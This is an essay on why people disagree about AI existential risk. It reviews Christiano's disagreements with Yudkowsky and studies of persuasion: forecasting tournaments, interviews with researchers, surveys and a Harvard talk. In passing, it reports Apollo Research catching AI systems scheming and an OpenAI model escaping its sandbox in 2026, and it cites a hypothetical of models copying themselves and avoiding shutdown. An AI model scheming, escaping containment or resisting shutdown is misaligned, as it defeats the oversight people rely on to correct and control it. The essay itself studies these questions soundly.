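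Elizabeth, who writes the blog Aceso Under Glass, argues that unclear reasoning makes more work for critics. A critic can dispute a stated reason, but if the reason is unclear, the critic has to imagine and answer every possible one, and still expect to have missed some. Elizabeth gives the example of public health bodies that said early in the covid pandemic that the virus was not airborne because its particles were larger than 5 microns. They gave no source for this threshold. A researcher spent dozens or even hundreds of hours tracing it, and found that it probably came from studies of tuberculosis.

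She calls the quality that spares critics this work epistemic legibility, and points out that it doesn't determine whether a claim is true. Clear writers are at a disadvantage, because critics answer them and ignore vague ones. A vague writer may then conclude from the silence that nobody has a good answer.

In April 2023 Nicholas Kross argued that people who work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, can't send doubters to a textbook, as biologists can reasonably do with a creationist. Biologists agree on what belongs in the textbook, but alignment has no settled common assumptions, and even people who have read the same Sequences reject one another's approaches. Kross concluded that alignment writers have to be unusually clear. They should write out steps that seem too obvious to mention, draw diagrams, and stop assuming that an intelligent reader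 will fill the gaps.

One commenter replied that this takes a lot of work, and that researchers often do better to write for people who share their premises and accept that others will have trouble following. Kross agreed that clarity matters less within such a group. Another commenter pointed out that anyone who thinks AI is going to kill everyone will eventually have to tell everyone. A third doubted that writing more would help, since few outsiders read a long piece carefully to the end.

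One of Yudkowsky's defenders insisted that the Sequences already did everything Kross asked for, and linked to many of the posts as proof. Another commenter asked for a summary of Yudkowsky's views on consciousness and ethics. The defender pasted in one written by ChatGPT, and the questioner objected that it named positions without explaining how any of them worked. The questioner thought that if even sympathetic readers struggle to condense Yudkowsky's arguments, the arguments are probably unclear. This is only one exchange, and it was not about AI risk, but a critic with only an afternoon to spend would have learned little from the defender's links.

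### People who know the arguments and disagree

Missing steps can't explain why some people who have worked on the subject for years still disagree. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* in the month it appeared. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) lists 19 points of agreement with Yudkowsky and 27 of disagreement. Christiano agreed that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. He also agreed that developers must get alignment right on the first try that really matters, but he thought Yudkowsky often confused this with the claim that they can't learn from experiments and smaller failures beforehand. Christiano expected them to learn a lot that way.

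Another disagreement concerns Yudkowsky's analogy with evolution, which Christiano already knows but thinks is weak. He thinks animal breeding is a better comparison, because developers can deliberately shape what they train. If breeders had selected humans for friendliness and for accepting correction, he expects that humans would quite likely have both traits, at least across the present range of human behaviour. Such breeding might still fail at levels of ability far beyond ours.

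Christiano finds many of Yudkowsky's points about how AI systems behave in situations unlike their training roughly right, but "way too sloppy to reach reasonable conclusions after several steps of inference". He also argues that just as there can be several routes to disaster, there can be several ways to avoid it, perhaps even more, because AI systems that cause trouble on purpose will exist only if people have already failed at part of the problem.

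Yudkowsky may understand something that he has not managed to put into words. But a commenter who had debated him recalled him often saying that he found these ideas hard to explain. The commenter thought that someone who understood them well enough to justify such confidence would have found it easier. An early commenter on the 2007 essay had proposed a similar rule, that anyone who can't explain an idea to a layman, given enough time, does not understand it. Another reader answered that a distinguished mathematician may be worse at explaining arithmetic to eight-year-olds than a schoolteacher who knows less mathematics.

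The mathematician is a fair counterexample, but Christiano, unlike the eight-year-old, knows the field. He suggests another way to check intuitions that Yudkowsky can't spell out. If the past twenty years support those intuitions, they should help Yudkowsky predict events better than people who don't share them, and Christiano offered to make competing predictions. Otherwise the two sides have only the arguments to go on, just as two mathematicians with opposite hunches about a theorem have to settle the matter by proof.

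Another commenter had privately written a list of disagreements with *AGI Ruin* and was pleased to find that it overlapped heavily with Christiano's. Yudkowsky asked why the list had been private and urged people who disagreed with him to speak up.

In 2023 the forecaster Nuño Sempere gave a reason why sceptics might be heard less. People whom the case for AI risk convinces may spend years improving it, while people who find it absurd do something else. The written arguments for AI risk will then look stronger than those against it, whether or not the believers are right. Members of Sempere's forecasting group compared the believers to Christian apologists, who can answer objections that their opponents have never thought of. Sempere added that he had needed some time to understand Aquinas's proofs of God's existence, and then to see why they fail. A listener's failure to find a mistake in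 an argument is therefore weaker evidence for it than it seems.

Sempere had also heard believers say that each newcomer has their own reason for doubt, and that discussing it with them can convince them. He would rather collect all the objections and weigh them together. A believer could convince many people one at a time without ever considering the whole case against the claim.

Sempere put the chance of doom by 2070 at about 10 percent and thought estimates of 70 or 80 percent were probably wrong. He acknowledged weaknesses in the essay, including that it responded to a worldview he had met between 2016 and 2019 and that perhaps nobody still held. He also suspected that older worries about AI systems that scheme might not carry over to systems built with deep learning, but in tests the year after the essay came out, Apollo Research caught some deep learning systems scheming.

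Believers can fairly reply that these critics dispute the size of the risk, not whether it is serious. A 10 percent chance of doom is still alarming, and Christiano accepts many of the steps that puzzle newcomers. Inferential distance could explain why a legislator who knows AI only from chatbots dismisses the subject, but it can't explain why Christiano rejects Yudkowsky's near certainty. The experts also remained divided after further discussion. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, written for LessWrong's review of its 2022 posts, still describes two camps, which it calls "Prosers" and "Poets", represented by Christiano and Yudkowsky.

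### Three predictions

If people reject the case for AI risk mainly because of inferential distance, teaching them the steps should change their minds. If the argument is weak, their views should stay the same, or they should become more doubtful once they see which premise the conclusion depends on. Sempere's point about apologists complicates this test, because a polished case can persuade people before they hear the best answer to it. A fair test would teach the objections with equal care and check whether any change of mind lasts.

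If inferential distance explains the disagreement, then people who know the argument well should also mostly agree with it. Surveying AI risk researchers would be a poor test, since many entered the field because they already believed in the danger. A better test would be to recruit well-informed people who disagree, pay them to study both sides, and see whether their views converge.

The remaining prediction is that people who reject the argument will be unable to restate it. An ideological Turing test can check this. In the test, a person explains an opposing view, and its holders judge whether the explanation could have come from one of them. A sceptic who can explain all six steps to Yudkowsky's satisfaction, and then say which one is false, is not missing a step. Believers should take the test too. Christiano doubted that Yudkowsky could explain his opponents' views well enough to pass.

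## What happened when AI risk arguments were tested, 2022 to 2026

Since 2022, researchers have tested parts of all three predictions. The closest test grew out of a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. AI specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) estimated threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. The median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 percent. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that four months of discussion did not materially move either side.

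The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never really encountered the arguments before. He doubted that even a smart person could absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. This is the inferential distance explanation, and the institute designed its next study partly to test it.

### Eight weeks with the other side's arguments

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (March 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration that Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran in April and May 2023. A journal version followed in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. The team recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers. The sceptics began with introductory readings on AI risk and could question experts from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone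 from the other group, in which each had to summarize the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25 percent to 20 percent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one gave a reason resembling a sceptic's argument, which was a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived.

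At the end, the researchers asked everyone for the best three arguments on each side. The sceptics' lists of the case for concern closely matched the concerned group's own, and included instrumental convergence, the difficulty of alignment and the commercial pressure on AI companies to be careless. Some sceptics knew the argument for instrumental convergence but did not trust it. One, writing as an exasperated member of the concerned group, complained that the sceptics had offered no convincing reason to dismiss it. Another said he or she had followed the arguments for it, but believed such thought experiments "should be treated with a high degree of skepticism".

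This falls short of a full ideological Turing test, because the researchers compared the lists themselves and did not ask each side to judge the other's. Some participants complained that their opponents misunderstood them. Rosenberg and colleagues also allow that there may be a deeper understanding than being able to summarize an argument, and that it may take longer to reach. They call their evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in the summary and "strong" in the conclusion, and "moderate" seems right for 22 people. They chose sceptics whose estimates were below 1 percent in the 2022 tournament, so most of the sceptics had already heard a version of the case and rejected it. The study therefore provides little evidence about people hearing it for the first time.

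### What still divided them

The concerned participants and the sceptics both gave a probability of about 90 percent that AI would outperform humans at more than 95 percent of economically relevant mental work by 2100. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, they disagreed mainly about how soon AI would far surpass humans at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

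Much of the gap between the sceptics and the concerned group was about timing. The sceptics saw a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group a 40 percent chance, that within the next thousand years AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes, such as extinction or the loss of half the population.

The groups also differed over how to reason about the future. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with several steps. One of them said that extinction would require a long series of events, each turning out about as badly as it could. A concerned participant replied that the future could go in many ways and that humans survive in very few of them. This is the same dispute over whether extinction requires one chain of events or could happen by several routes. Explaining what an agent is can't settle it, and the participants still disagreed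 after weeks of listening to each other.

The sceptics said that demonstrations would do more than theory to change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues asked what participants would think if, by 2030, METR or a similar group of independent testers concluded that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. This would raise the median sceptic's risk estimate from 0.1 to 1 percent, but the median sceptic saw only a 1 percent chance of such a finding. The concerned group put that chance at 25 percent. The researchers calculated that learning whether testers had reached that conclusion would close only about 5 percent of the gap between a typical pair of opponents.

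Trust mattered too. If at least three of five named alignment researchers, Christiano and Soares among them, halved their own estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25 percent to 6 percent, while the median sceptic's would not change. Of all the events considered, the sceptics would learn most from other superforecasters becoming more worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of new evidence. The engineer who gave up raising AI risk over lunch might have attributed it to a wish to fit in, and the study can't show which explanation is right.

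All these estimates date from the spring of 2023, when GPT-4 was new. The sceptics have since seen some of the demonstrations they asked for, including Apollo Research's tests and the OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox in 2026. AI has also advanced faster than either side expected. In the 2022 tournament, the specialists predicted that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters predicted 2035, but AI reached that standard in 2025. The sceptics might give quite different estimates now.

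Debates in other fields also end in stalemate. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars in other fields who had worked with their opponents. About 34 percent reported a change in belief, 24 percent reported none, and 41 percent said it was complicated. People who have committed to a position seldom give it up, whether or not they understand the alternative.

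### Experts who don't know the terms

Inferential distance is more likely to explain disagreement among machine learning researchers who have never studied AI risk. In February and March 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, most of them chosen at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. In each interview, which lasted 40 to 60 minutes, Gates presented arguments for risk from advanced AI and discussed the researcher's objections.

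According to the *Draft quantitative analysis of interviews*, 24 of the 58 researchers whom Gates asked said the conversation had changed their mind about something. Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to say yes, especially if they were frustrated with the interview. If none of the 39 researchers Gates didn't ask had changed their minds, the proportion would be about a quarter. That is still a fair number for a single conversation, although they may not have changed their minds about the size of the risk. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates concluded that established researchers have more settled views of the world, and that changing their minds takes careful, individual dialogue.

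For a later survey, Severin Field used the language model Claude to extract objections from 42 of these interviews, then turned the most common into nine statements for experts to rate. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports answers from 111 people, about 10 percent of those he emailed. Most were academics in machine learning, and about 9 percent were safety researchers.

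Field also asked how well respondents knew certain terms. According to the abstract, only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the body of the paper that figure is for those who knew it fairly well or well. Another 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves about 16 percent who knew a little about it. People who knew the term better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. The correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for about 5 percent of the variation in answers (0.23² ≈ 0.05).

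Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. The correlation would look the same if concern led to familiarity, since people who already worry about AI choose to study AI safety and learn its vocabulary there. Safety researchers' agreement that the risks are overstated averaged 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, while academics' averaged 3.27. Even a small group with such different views could produce much of a correlation this weak, and Field reports the correlation only for the whole sample.

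Knowing the term for a step in the argument is also a poor measure of whether someone has taken that step. In the survey, 51 percent of respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs will spontaneously develop drives towards self-preservation and control. This is close to the meaning of instrumental convergence, but far fewer respondents knew that term. Specialised terms are often unfamiliar even within machine learning. In the same survey, 41 percent had never heard of, or had only heard of, Markov random fields, a way of representing how uncertain quantities depend on one another.

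In the survey, the safety researchers rated their own knowledge of such machine learning concepts slightly lower than the others did, so inferential distance may run in both directions. A safety researcher who has never trained a model may lack the background to follow an engineer whose doubts rest on years of watching models fail, and may mistake the engineer's objection for ignorance. This remains only a possibility, because the difference was small and self-reported.

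Field also ran an experiment in which respondents read one of four short passages, assigned at random, and then rated the nine statements again. Three passages warned about technology, including an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on the alignment problem. The fourth was a news article that did not mention AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly, but Field could not show that the readings had caused the increase. Only 87 people completed this part, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment would probably have missed a modest effect.

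This result is some evidence against the hope that one well-chosen article will be enough to persuade people. It does not count against inferential distance, because anyone who accepts that idea would expect five minutes of reading to cover only a few steps. A few readers also objected to particular premises. One, who had understood the argument and thought it was bad, complained that a passage extrapolated naively from a graph, and compared this to assuming that Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) would continue until transistors became impossibly small.

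### Short arguments for the public

The research group AI Impacts tested even shorter arguments on members of the American public in 2024. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports that about 570 people took part over four rounds, 500 of them in the largest. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument, and estimated again.

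In the largest round, 20 percent of people raised their estimates, 15 percent lowered them and 65 percent gave the same answer. The average rise was about 1.3 percent. Roughly 100 people moved up and 75 moved down, so chance could plausibly explain the difference.

A fair test of the first prediction has to teach the objections too. When AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. Many of those who lowered their estimates had still called the argument fairly compelling. However, only 40 people saw the counterarguments, which appeared without replies, so the sceptical side had the last word. One commenter suggested adding a response to each counterargument to see whether the direction of change would reverse again.

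The way people entered their answers affected the results. Those who used a slider changed their estimates much more often than those who chose from buttons, in both directions, perhaps because it is hard to hit the same spot on a slider twice. Those who used buttons gave lower estimates before reading anything, possibly because buttons for "under 1 percent" and "1 to 5 percent" made low answers seem respectable. If the input method matters this much, a shift of 1.3 percent is very weak evidence of what the arguments did.

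AI Impacts also included a dummy argument, which said only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, which makes their ratings of what they found convincing nearly useless. It was third worst at raising their risk estimates, so changes in those estimates may have reflected what the arguments said.

The argument from expert opinion did worst. It included experts' estimate of around 5 percent for the probability of extinction, while the average participant had started at 24 percent, so some may have moved towards the experts' number. The result therefore may not count against ControlAI's habit of opening with famous signatories. The arguments that raised estimates most were about familiar human processes getting out of control, such as dangerous tools or the speed of change. Arguments about AI systems as a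 new kind of agent came next. We would expect that order from inferential distance, since people already know about dangerous tools, but AI Impacts did not check the results carefully enough for the ranking to be strong evidence.

### An evening at Harvard

A longer explanation seemed to do more. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for 13 minutes, answered objections from the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes, and then took audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. The survey asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

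People who knew least about the subject moved most:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One further person had heard nothing about the subject before. Familiarity was self-reported, and the change among experts comes from two people.

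Inferential distance predicts this pattern, because newcomers have the most steps still to learn. But newcomers are also the least equipped to resist a confident speaker, so they might have moved just as far towards a sceptic's view if a sceptic had spoken for an hour instead. The study had no control group, such as an audience that heard a different talk, and nobody checked whether the newcomers could explain the argument afterwards or still believed it a month later.

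Two other results fit inferential distance less well. Before the event, newcomers' estimates were about as high as everyone else's, although people who don't know the steps of an argument should find its conclusion harder to believe. After the event, those who knew least gave higher estimates than those who knew most, so newcomers did not simply catch up with the well informed.

Self-selection may explain the high starting point, since people who attend an evening talk about a book with that title are not typical. Before Soares spoke, 93 percent of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. When a 2023 survey asked AI researchers a similar question about the probability of extinction, without the assumption that companies would go unimpeded, the median answer was 5 percent. About half of the roughly 180 people present are missing from the comparison,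 and some who stayed may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who also co-wrote the study. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these problems. Their result shows that an hour can change the views of willing newcomers, but it does not show how people who would never have attended would respond.

### Fear of death and nearer harms

A rival explanation is that people understand the warning well enough but would rather not think about it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that reminders of death make people defensive, so they minimise or reject the message. They also argue that people underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. On this account, more explanation would not help much, and campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead.

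Their evidence that people avoid thoughts of death comes from psychological research on other subjects, such as cancer care. They did not test whether this avoidance explains reactions to AI risk, but in October 2025 they did test which of 18 messages would make 1,063 Americans most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. Respondents saw four messages at a time and picked the strongest and the weakest. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last.

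This is good evidence of which subjects people find most motivating, at least when they have to choose, but it doesn't show which claims they believe. Someone who fully accepted that AI might kill everyone could still be quicker to sign a petition about their own job. The method also measures only each message's strength relative to the others, so a message can come last and still move many people.

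The result doesn't favour fear of death over inferential distance as an explanation either, because a warning about jobs takes far fewer steps to understand than a warning about extinction. Two details count against fear of death. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk, though they are about as grim. Trippenbach and colleagues also note that the public responded strongly to reports of teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots, even though those reports were about death. Their other suggestion, that people respond to dangers they can connect with their own lives, fits both details better.
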